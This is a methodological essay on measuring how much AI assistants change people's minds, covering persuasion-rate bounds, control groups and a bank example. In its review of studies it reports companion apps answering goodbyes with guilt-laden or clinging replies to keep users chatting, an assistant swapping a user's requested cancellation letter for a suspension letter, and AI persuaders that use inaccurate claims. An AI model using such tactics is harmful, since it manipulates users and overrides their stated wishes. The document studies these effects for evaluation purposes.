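Real people may not follow the model, and the evidence on distance is mixed. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) cites a 2004 finding by Yaniv that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own opinion. In the city manager game, however, the fitted weights, which count distant rounds most, were higher than the simple averages, so players must have followed the advice more closely in at least some of the rounds where they started far from it. There were only two rounds for each source, so this could be a peculiarity of the tasks.

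Research on people's confidence in their own answers gives a more consistent picture, though most of it predates current AI systems. Pescetelli and Yeung asked people which of two boxes contained more dots, then played them a virtual adviser's opinion. They proposed that the surer people are of an answer, the more they take disagreement as a sign that the adviser is unreliable. A simple model built on this idea reproduced the main patterns in whom participants trusted, including when nobody told them the right answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the main influences on people's response to advice were their own confidence, how confident the advice was, whether it agreed with them, and whether they thought AI or people were better at the task. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that agreeing with a model on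 answers people were confident about affected how much they relied on it, and that the size of this effect depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with it.

These results support asking about certainty separately, but they don't show how much weight to give it. Participants had no savings or political loyalties at stake when they judged the number of dots in a box. In the experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung and by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants also answered on a scale from complete confidence in one option to complete confidence in the other. More confident participants therefore started further from advice that disagreed with them, so the initial answer alone can't separate the effect of certainty from that of distance.

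### A commitment-weighted index

With separate measures of commitment, an evaluator can sort initial opponents into levels and combine the results in one index:

index = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of opponents at each level, c is the number of them the system moved, and w is the weight for that level. To measure only the system's influence, c should exclude people who would have moved without it. The evaluator estimates how many would have done so with a control group at each level. The index is 0 if the system moved nobody and 1 if it moved everyone.

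Suppose systems A and B each talk with 100 loosely committed and 100 firmly committed opponents of the fund. A concession from a loosely committed opponent has a weight of 1, and the table shows each system's score for different weights on a concession from a firmly committed opponent.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely committed opponents moved | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Firmly committed opponents moved | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
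| Index with a firm weight of 1 | 30/200 = 0.150 | 22/200 = 0.110 |
| Index with a firm weight of 1.67 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Index with a firm weight of 3 | 30/400 = 0.075 | 46/400 = 0.115 |

System A wins if every concession counts the same, and system B wins if a firm one counts three times as much. They tie at the *break-even weight*, which is A's lead among the loosely committed divided by B's lead among the firmly committed:

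break-even weight = (30 − 10) / (12 − 0) = 1.67

B ranks higher if a firm concession is worth more than 1.67 loose ones. If one system had moved more people at both levels of commitment, it would rank higher at any positive weight.

The break-even weight is an estimate. In another sample of 100 firmly committed customers, B might easily move 7 or 19 instead of 12. If the other counts stayed the same, the break-even weight would be 2.9 or 1.05, respectively. A bank that had chosen a weight of 2 therefore couldn't be sure which system to rank first.

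The weight can be based on customers' prices for switching. If the typical price is £20 among the loosely committed and £50 among the firmly committed, a concession from a firmly committed customer could have a weight of 2.5. The evaluator should register the weight, the rule for sorting people into levels, and the system's goal before seeing the results. Otherwise a company selling system A could look at the results and then decide to weight all concessions equally.

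A control group can also remove one reason for giving more weight to concessions from firmly committed savers. Without one, an evaluator might add weight because these savers seldom move on their own. But a control group already accounts for savers who would have moved anyway, so the extra weight would count the same fact twice. Any extra weight that remains must be justified by the view that overcoming firm resistance shows a stronger system, or that the saver gave up more.

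Some evaluators will reject any weighting by prior commitment. If two customers each lose £2,000 in a bad fund, the loss is the same whether or not they had meant to stay in savings. A regulator concerned with losses should therefore give every concession a weight of 1, while one who wants to protect people who are easily led may care most about system A.

The mix of customers also affects the index. Suppose system A talks with 160 loosely committed and 40 firmly committed opponents and still moves 30% of the loosely committed and none of the firmly committed. With a firm weight of 3, its score rises from 0.075 to 48/280, or 0.171, even though it is no more persuasive. Before comparing systems used at different banks, the evaluator should apply each system's rates to the same standard mix.

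Sorting people into the wrong group can also distort the results. If 10 of the 100 customers in the firm group are in fact loosely committed, system A will probably move about three of them and appear to have overcome firm resistance when it hasn't. Repeating the baseline questions reduces such errors, as does leaving a gap between the levels, for example by treating people with middling scores as a separate group. With three levels, however, no single break-even weight exists unless the evaluator links the weights by a rule, such as 1, w and w².

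A report on these two systems should therefore begin with the four counts and their margins of error, then give the break-even weight, and end with the index and its registered weight. A reader who cares only about settled plans then needs to read only the counts of 0 and 12. If the outcome is an amount or a probability, the report should also give the typical change at each level of commitment, because 12 firmly committed customers who each moved £50 are a different result from 12 who emptied their savings accounts.

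## Estimating how many concessions the system caused

Some customers who drop their opposition to the fund after talking with the assistant would have dropped it anyway, and the evaluator can use a control group to estimate how many. The amount of change the evaluator attributes to the assistant depends on what the control group does instead and on whether the assistant turned anyone against the fund.

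### Why opponents move when nobody persuades them

Suppose 1,200 customers rate the fund from 0 to 100, and the bank counts anyone above 50 as in favour and everyone else as an opponent. 400 customers have a settled view of 45, and the other 800 have a settled view of 20. Nobody's view changes, but each answer is 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability. On the first questionnaire, about 200 of the customers whose view is 45 answer 35 and about 200 answer 55, while the other 800 answer 10 or 30. The bank therefore classes about 1,000 customers as opponents. When it asks them again, about 100 of the 200 who answered 35 now answer 55. One opponent in ten appears to have conceded, although nobody has tried to persuade them.

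Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it also makes very high certainty scores tend to fall on a second reading. The changes cancel out across all 1,200 customers because about 100 of those who first answered 55 now answer 35. A bank that follows up only the opponents misses the customers who moved from 55 to 35.

Other opponents really do change their minds, whether because of the baseline questions, a cut in interest rates or a talk with a relative.

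All of this also happens in a control group if the evaluator treats both groups alike. Everyone answers the baseline questions, and the evaluator uses the answers to identify opponents. A computer then randomly assigns the opponents to the assistant or the control, and both groups answer the same questions again after the same interval. Comparing opponents who used the assistant with all the customers who didn't would be a mistake. In the example, those customers would show no net change, so the evaluator would wrongly attribute to the assistant the 10% of opponents who moved by chance.

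Even with random assignment, the difference between the groups includes any answers given out of politeness. Customers who have just heard a case for the fund know which answer would please the bank, while those who chatted about recipes do not.

### Neutral chats, static text and human persuaders

To estimate the assistant's whole effect, the evaluator can have the control group chat with an AI system about something unrelated. Both groups then spend about the same time typing to a chatbot, so the novelty or tedium of doing so can't explain the difference between them. The subject has to be unrelated because a chat about holidays, for example, might remind savers that they want to keep some cash.

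A control group that reads a static text making the same case shows how much the conversation adds to the argument. The evidence on that effect is mixed. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four types of persuasive AI, all of which changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither tailoring the message nor letting people interact with the AI had much more effect than a single generic message. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes a British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants, in which dialogue was substantially more effective than reading a static argument. The studies used different texts, models and issues, any of which could explain the disagreement.

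As with the one-sided cards in Google DeepMind's experiments, comparing the assistant with static text understates its total effect if the text also persuades people. A leaflet is a good control for a bank that already posts one to every saver and wants to know whether the assistant will change anything. A regulator who wants to know how many people the assistant persuaded needs a third group that receives neither.

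Comparing the assistant with a human persuader has the same limitation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so this figure can't show how many people changed their minds because of the debate. GPT-4 could have won just as often whether both persuaded many people or hardly any.

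### The persuasion rate and its history

The difference between the groups is a share of all opponents, including those who would have come round by themselves. The *persuasion rate* leaves them out:

persuasion rate = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

Y(1) is 1 if a customer would end in favour of the fund after talking with the assistant, and 0 if not. Y(0) is the same customer's outcome without the conversation. The formula gives the probability that a customer would end in favour after the conversation, among those who would not have done so without it. This group differs slightly from the initial opponents, because an opponent who would have changed her mind anyway has a Y(0) of 1.

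The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed a measure of this kind in 2007, when they studied how Fox News affected the Republican vote. Some American towns could get the channel on local cable in 2000 and others couldn't, but most people in the towns that had it did not watch. The formula that other researchers adopted corrects for this:

common formula = rise in the share who act / (rise in the share exposed × share who would not act without the message)

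In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) used the persuasion rate to compare studies of advertising, elections, fundraising and investment. They show how a small change can imply a high rate. If a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01/(0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. They estimated rates of 11.6% for Fox News and 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998. They did not expect the rate to be constant, since it depends on the message, the audience and what people believed beforehand.

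Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, showed that the formula does not generally measure the intended probability, and often overstates it. The formula combines figures from two different groups, as the New Haven example shows. Turnout was 47.2% among people on the canvassers' list and 44.8% among the rest, and canvassing reached 27.9% of the list. Dividing the 2.4-point rise by 27.9% gives an effect of 8.6 points among the people reached. The formula then divides this by 55.2%, the share of the whole control group who did not vote.

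The 15.6% figure therefore divides the effect on people who answered the door by the share of the whole population who would otherwise have stayed at home. If only 40% of those who answered would otherwise have stayed at home, the persuasion rate among them was 21.5%. For the whole population, including people who never answer the door and may be harder to persuade, Jun and Lee's result shows only that the rate was at least 4.3% (2.4/55.2), assuming canvassing put nobody off voting.

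The formula can even produce an impossible result. Suppose a bank switches on its assistant for a random half of its customers, and a fifth of them open it. In the other half, 50% buy the fund. None of the customers who open the assistant would have bought the fund otherwise, but the assistant persuades 60% of them. The purchase rate rises by 12 percentage points, and the formula gives 0.12/(0.20 × 0.50), or 120%.

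In most chatbot experiments, everyone in the treatment group talks with the system and nobody in the control group does. The estimate then needs no correction for exposure, but another difficulty remains.

### What 30% against 10% can show

Two randomly assigned groups reveal only Dahl's p₁ and p₂, here the shares of opponents who end in favour with and without the assistant. Jun and Lee proved that these two shares limit the persuasion rate to a range:

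(p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂) ≤ persuasion rate ≤ p₁ / (1 − p₂)

The lower limit is 0 if the left side is negative, and the upper limit is 1 if the right side exceeds 1. Narrowing the range from the same two shares requires further assumptions.

Suppose 30% of opponents who talk with the assistant end in favour of the fund, compared with 10% of the control group. The difference is 20 points. The lower bound is 20/90, or 22.2%, and the upper bound is 30/90, or 33.3%. For every 100 opponents, either of these sets of customers would produce the same results:

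| Where the customer would end | Assistant puts nobody off | Assistant puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| In favour with or without the assistant | 10 | 0 |
| In favour only with the assistant | 20 | 30 |
| In favour only without the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Opposed either way | 70 | 60 |
| **Persuasion rate** | **20/90 = 22.2%** | **30/90 = 33.3%** |

In the right-hand column, ten customers would have come to like the fund more without the assistant's pitch, but it annoyed them. The assistant therefore caused between 20 and 30 of the 30 concessions that the bank observed.

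If the assistant never makes a user less likely to concede, the persuasion rate equals the lower bound. Jun and Lee note that persuasive messages usually push in one direction, which makes this assumption reasonable in many cases. It would fail for a viewer who distrusts Fox News so much that watching it makes him less likely to vote Republican.

The evaluator can't confirm the assumption that the assistant put no one off, but can look for signs that it is false. If customers who said at the start that they distrusted the bank end in favour less often with the assistant than without it, and the gap is too large to be chance, the assistant has put some of them off. The opposite result doesn't show that the assumption is true, because the assistant may have put some customers in the group off while persuading more of them.

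Noise in people's answers also makes the assumption less plausible. A customer with a settled view of 45 might answer 55 in the control group and 35 after talking with the assistant, even if the assistant had no effect on her. If people's answers under the two conditions were unrelated, 27 of the 90 would end in favour only with the assistant, and the persuasion rate would be 30%. Some of those 27 would differ only by chance, so it is safer to report the whole range for survey answers. For purchases, the lower bound is easier to defend as the persuasion rate, because people seldom buy things by accident.

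The range is also separate from sampling error, so more data makes the bounds more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. With 100 opponents in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 11 points. With 1,000 in each group, it falls to about 3, but the bounds stay at 22.2% and 33.3%.

Some researchers use "persuasion rate" for a simple share, as Salvi and colleagues do for the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. If p₂ is the 20% expected by chance and the sales talk dissuaded nobody from choosing a sponsored book, the conditional rate is (61.2 − 20)/80, or about 52%, for active persuasion and (40.7 − 20)/80, or about 26%, for concealed persuasion. If the control is instead the chat that only listed the sponsored book first, the rate for active persuasion falls to 47%. Because studies calculate persuasion rates differently, it helps to check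 each study's method before comparing them.

### AI against lay people, debaters and canvassers

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* use both a neutral chat and human persuaders as controls. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions about a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI model that argued for the policy, with a person who did the same, or with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

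The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance to succeed. The selected lay people came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that everyone argued for. The best performers in every group except the ordinary lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

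| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the policies 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected lay people | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
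| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's own effect, estimated by adding the last two columns, is about 13 or 14 points. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The table makes coaching's effect on the gap look smaller than the researchers' estimate, which compares the debaters only with the AI conversations from the same experiment. In that comparison, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

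Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI still moved people nearly 10 points more than the neutral chat did, but it would have appeared to have no influence if the debaters had been the only control.

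#### How many opponents changed sides

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the human persuaders' overall rate (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1).

The paper's main text does not give the share of opponents who changed sides after the neutral chat. Without that number, we can't convert the 48% into a persuasion rate. Some of the 48% probably started just below the midpoint and would have crossed it by chance, like the lukewarm customers in the first example.

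The results for human persuaders allow a rough guess. Every group moved attitudes in the intended direction on average, so the neutral chat probably converted no more than 24% of opponents. If it converted exactly 24% and the AI put nobody off, the AI's persuasion rate was 24/76, or about 32%. If the neutral chat converted nobody, the rate was 48%. A more exact figure requires knowing what share of opponents the neutral chat converted.

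The figures for opponents also don't show how firmly people held their views. The AI's lead fell from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy to 3.7 at the 75th. The researchers point out that people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

#### Donations to Save the Children

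The fourth experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. People who talked with the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who talked with a canvasser, or about 15p more each. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 points and the canvassers by 6.6. Comparing the AI only with canvassers would therefore have missed almost a third of its influence.

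Compared with the canvassers, the AI also increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 points. The second figure is harder to interpret because some people who donated after talking with the AI would have given nothing to a canvasser. The two groups of donors therefore differ, even though the researchers assigned everyone at random. Comparing the average amount given across all participants, with non-donors counted as zero, avoids this problem.

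#### Inaccurate claims and the feeling of being lied to

Asking users whether the system lied to them is unlikely to reveal whether a concession rested on false information. In the policy experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them felt they had learned just as much as people who heard fewer.

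An automated system judged which claims were accurate, and its errors could have made the correlation look somewhat weaker than it is. Even so, a correlation this low means users' suspicions are a poor substitute for checking the claims.

#### Effects after several months

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the policy experiments answered the same questions. In the conversations with both measurements, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero.

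The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on what the participants gave.

The researchers argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a fair argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it is little help in interpreting the 11 points that disappeared, which could be real changes of mind that wore off, polite answers, or some of each. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, although they analysed it with the models they had registered for the original experiments.

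How much the fading matters to a bank depends on when the customer acts. If the assistant persuades Helen to move her savings today, the money may still be in the fund after her enthusiasm has gone. If it only raises her opinion of the fund and she decides next summer, the later measurement is more relevant. An evaluator should therefore report the interval between the conversation and the measurement with every count of concessions.

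### What to preregister

An evaluator who has registered the system's goal can still change the result through later choices, such as who counts as an opponent. Helen's bank could register the following before the first conversation:

- **Opponents:** customers who planned, in both baseline questionnaires, to put nothing in the stock fund.
- **Control:** a chat of similar length with the same model about the features of the app.
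- **Outcome:** money moved into the stock fund within 30 days, and again after six months.
- **Estimate:** the difference in percentage points and both bounds on the persuasion rate, with a separate result for each level of commitment.
- **Exclusions:** only for reasons known before the computer assigns a customer to a group.
- **Sample size:** about 60 opponents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting 30% against 10%, or about 3,800 to detect 12% against 10%.

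The plan should also name the statistical model. In the policy experiments, the researchers estimated each person's final answer from the initial answer, the policy, the group and the number of earlier conversations. Including the initial answer makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the variation between people. The model also allowed for differences between individual persuaders and between participants. Because 4,055 people produced 16,088 conversations, treating each conversation as a separate person would have made the margins of error too small.

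### People who drop out

Customers who find the assistant irritating may close the app before answering the final questions, and those who remain will then look more persuadable than the original group. In the four experiments with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner. In two of them, fewer people dropped out of the AI and neutral-chat groups than out of the others. The researchers therefore calculated *Lee bounds*, which show how much uneven dropout could have changed the result, and the AI's lead over human persuaders remained positive.

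To see how these bounds work, suppose the bank assigns 1,000 opponents to each group. In the assistant group, 900 finish and 270 of them (30%) favour the fund. In the control group, 950 finish and 95 of them (10%) favour it. The control group has 50 extra finishers, who may be the sort of people the assistant would have driven away. The bank doesn't know who they are, so it removes 50 people from the control group in the two most extreme ways:

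- If all 50 favoured the fund, 45 of the remaining 900 do, or 5%. The assistant's effect is 25 points.
- If all 50 opposed it, 95 of the remaining 900 favour it, or 10.6%. The effect is 19.4 points.

These bounds apply to customers who would finish whichever group they were in. They assume that the assistant drove some customers away but kept nobody who would have left the neutral chat.

A more cautious evaluator can instead fill in the missing answers with the two most extreme possibilities. If all 100 missing customers in the assistant group opposed the fund and all 50 in the control group favoured it, the effect on everyone who started would be 12.5 points. In the opposite case, it would be 27.5 points. Calculating this range requires no assumption about who left, but the range widens quickly as more people drop out.

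If the outcome is a purchase, the bank can do better by using its own records. They show whether each of the 2,000 customers bought the fund, including those who closed the chat in annoyance and answered no more questions.

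## Measuring concessions in everyday use

When Helen opens her bank's app, nobody has recorded her plans beforehand or assigned her to a group. The evaluator may not know the outcome either. A bank can see whether Helen buys its fund, but the maker of a general chatbot seldom learns whether a user followed its advice about a pension. The evaluator has to find substitutes for the missing information, which vary widely in quality.

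### Random versions of a live assistant

The best substitute is to vary the deployed system at random. For each customer, a computer picks one of two prompts, identical except that one includes an instruction to promote the fund. The bank then looks up which customers bought the fund.

Suppose 20,000 customers open each version. With the promotional prompt, 600 of them (3.0%) buy the fund, and with the neutral prompt, 500 do (2.5%). The instruction to promote the fund raised the purchase rate by 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the instruction put nobody off buying, it caused about 100 of the 600 purchases. With only 2,000 customers in each group, the margin of error would be about 1 point, and the bank could easily miss the effect.

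Each customer should keep the same version throughout the test. Otherwise, Helen may hear the pitch on Monday and count as a neutral user on Friday. The bank should include everyone who opens the assistant, even those who leave after one message. It can leave out customers who never open the assistant, since they can't have known which version they had. The neutral version may still favour the fund a little, so measuring the assistant's whole effect requires a third group with no access to the assistant.

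Random assignment provides a control group but doesn't show what customers planned before the chat, so the 0.5 points measure influence without showing whether the assistant changed the mind of anyone with a settled plan. Before the chat, the bank could ask a random tenth of customers what they plan to do and how certain they are. It could also group customers using its existing records, such as whether they had turned the fund down before. A past refusal is a rough measure of commitment, but the conversation can't have altered it.

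### Comparing users with non-users over time

Many companies release an assistant to everyone at once, and customers decide whether to use it. Those who do may already have been more interested in investing, so simply comparing them with non-users would be misleading. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, show how to estimate persuasion rates from records of both groups before and after the release.

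They define two rates for the people who were exposed. The *forward persuasion rate* is the ordinary persuasion rate restricted to this group: among users who would not have held the fund without the assistant, the share who hold it with the assistant. The *backward persuasion rate*, which they call "reverse", starts from the result. Among users who now hold the fund, it is the share who would not have held it without the assistant. With Y(1) and Y(0) for a customer's outcome with and without the assistant, as before:

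forward rate = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0, exposed)

backward rate = P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1, exposed)

Suppose the assistant launches in June, and the bank checks who holds the fund in May and again in July.

| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who used the assistant | 10% | 28% | +18 points |
| Customers who did not | 6% | 10% | +4 points |

To estimate what users would have done without the assistant, the bank assumes *parallel trends*: without it, the share of users holding the fund would have risen by the same 4 points as among non-users. It would then have been 14% in July instead of 28%, so the assistant's effect is 14 points. If the assistant put nobody off, the rates are:

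forward rate = (28 − 14) / (100 − 14) = 16.3%

backward rate = (28 − 14) / 28 = 50%

If it did put some users off, Jun and Lee show that both figures are lower bounds.

The backward rate is closer to what someone counting concessions wants to know, but here it includes the 10% of users who already held the fund in May. If they would have kept it without the assistant, the assistant caused 14 of the 18 new purchases per 100 users, or 78%. Even these are not all concessions, since a user without the fund in May may have been planning to buy it.

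Parallel trends is a strong assumption for an assistant that people choose to open. For example, someone who has just inherited money may open it because she already wants to invest. If users' holdings would have risen by 12 points without the assistant, the effect shrinks from 14 points to 6, the forward rate falls to 7.7% and the backward rate falls to 21%. The bank can check whether the two groups' holdings moved together in the months before June. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but users may still have had a reason for investing that arose in June itself. Launching the assistant in different regions on different dates helps more, because customers don't choose the date. Jun and Lee extend their method to such staggered launches.

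The choice of scale also affects the result when the groups start at different levels. If, without the assistant, both groups would have had the same shift in log-odds rather than the same rise in percentage points, users would have reached 16.2% and the backward rate would be 42%. Jun and Lee allow other scales if the researcher specifies one in advance.

### Goodbyes to companion apps

A log with no survey or comparison group may still contain a user's starting position, because users sometimes say what they intend to do. For example, a user might type "I'm leaving my savings alone this year, but what's the rate?" An evaluator can use the earliest such statement as the baseline if it comes before the assistant's pitch. But most users never make one, and those who do may differ from the rest.

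Users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, regularly state an intention to leave by saying goodbye. The operator benefits if they keep chatting, because it earns money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye, and found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, so a study of goodbyes over-represents more engaged users.

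The researchers then audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to a goodbye from each. Two of them checked the replies for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or acting as though the user hadn't said goodbye. The share of replies with at least one tactic was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. GPT-4o played the user for four messages before the researchers sent a preset goodbye, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells". The audit therefore shows how the apps reply to a goodbye, but not how their customers respond. It also doesn't show whether the operators asked for these replies or the models learned them in training.

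To measure the effect on people, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, using GPT-4. After 15 minutes of chat, 1,161 American adults sent one of three prepared goodbyes and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 |
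| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five emotional replies prolonged the chat by more than chance would explain. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times the engagement, but that multiple looks dramatic because the neutral group sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, "one more thing" added about 82 seconds and between three and four messages. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked about as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15.

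It is less clear whether these people conceded. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75.4% of participants restated their wish to leave. Someone who writes "You can't stop me" has sent an extra message but hasn't changed her mind. After "one more thing", every participant in the sample showed curiosity, often by asking what it was, but a person can be curious and still intend to leave. Others were being polite, and some were annoyed. When the AI described grabbing the user's arm, it drew answers such as "weirdo...".

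Participants' ratings of their feelings were consistent with this. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short retorts. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, so the evidence that the replies kept people chatting is stronger than the evidence about why they kept chatting.

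Another weakness of the experiment as a measure of concessions is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to go on talking. A real customer's goodbye is better evidence that the person wants to leave, but nobody has randomised the replies to real goodbyes. An operator could do this in its own app. It should count a concession only when the user stays for, say, five minutes without repeating the wish to leave, and report shorter delays separately.

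Waiting for complaints would be a poor alternative, because the replies that best keep users talking may not provoke any. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the clinging and arm-grabbing ones made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "One more thing" reply, which had prolonged chats the most, had no detectable effect on either inclination.

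Users' actions can also differ from their stated intentions. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants in which an assistant could replace the cancellation letter they requested with one asking for a suspension. Of those who received the substitute, 75.0% sent it, including 11 people whose final stated intention was still to cancel. An evaluator who looked only at sent letters would count those 11 as concessions, although they had not given up their plan. Evaluators therefore need to know both what users did and what they think they agreed to.

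### Simulated users

A company can avoid the problem of missing data by simulating its users. One language model plays the persuader, and another plays the user and reports its opinion as the conversation goes on. This costs little and puts nobody's savings at risk, but the result is useful only if the simulated user changes opinion as a real user would.

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, ran such conversations on 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. The simulated user rated its agreement from 1 to 5, and the score was how far its rating moved toward 5, as a share of its initial distance from 5, much like a weight of advice. As a check, human annotators read 125 of the conversations and judged how much the simulated user agreed. Their judgments matched its own report of agreeing, disagreeing or being neutral 76% of the time, and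 differed from its ratings by an average of 0.51 points.

This shows that the ratings roughly fit what the model wrote, but not that a person who heard the same arguments would have changed their view as much. The study's closest test of that is a comparison with earlier research on human readers, which ranked three of the same persuaders in the same order. But two random rankings of three models agree one time in six. The choice of simulated user also made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted false claims far more than Llama-3.3-70B did, and the study doesn't show which of them is more like a bank's customers.

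Moore and colleagues tested simulated users more directly, using the conversations they had recorded with people. Their own simulator keeps a small network of beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into claims, the program adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs they relate to, and the model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

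A language model acting as judge gave this simulator 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing a person. Since the simulator scored slightly higher than real people, the judge was measuring plausibility rather than accuracy. For a stricter test of accuracy, the researchers took people's recorded beliefs on one topic, started the simulators from the same beliefs and compared the outcomes. The average error on a 100-point scale was 14.3 points for the belief-network simulator and 14.5 for the ordinary model. Predictions based on other people with similar starting beliefs had an error of 15.1. People who start with similar beliefs end up quite far apart, so this small test can't establish which simulator is better.

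The ordinary model's faults showed up when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false, without giving any argument. Its simulated user moved 7.6 points more than it did in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation, repetition moved it 89 points and GPT-5 moved it less than one. The belief network, by contrast, moved 6.9 points less for repetition than for argument.

The choice of simulator can change which assistant looks most influential. Among six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself ranked second with the ordinary simulated user and last with the belief network. A bank looking for the least persuasive assistant could therefore pick the wrong one if it used the wrong simulator. Simulations are a reasonable way to find conversations worth testing on people, but their scores don't estimate how many customers would concede.

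### Predicting belief change from transcripts

A model can instead read a real person's conversation and predict how far that person's belief moved. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In four of the six versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful or well-meaning.

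The researchers scored the transcripts using earlier software for detecting manipulative language. Most of the scores were uncorrelated with how much people's beliefs changed, and the best one, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with an average error of 14.3 points. But people moved 15.7 points on average, in one direction or the other, so guessing that nobody moved would have given an average error of 15.7. GPT-4o improved on that guess by less than a tenth, and the other models hardly improved on it or did slightly worse. Giving the models each person's age, income, personality and values made little difference.

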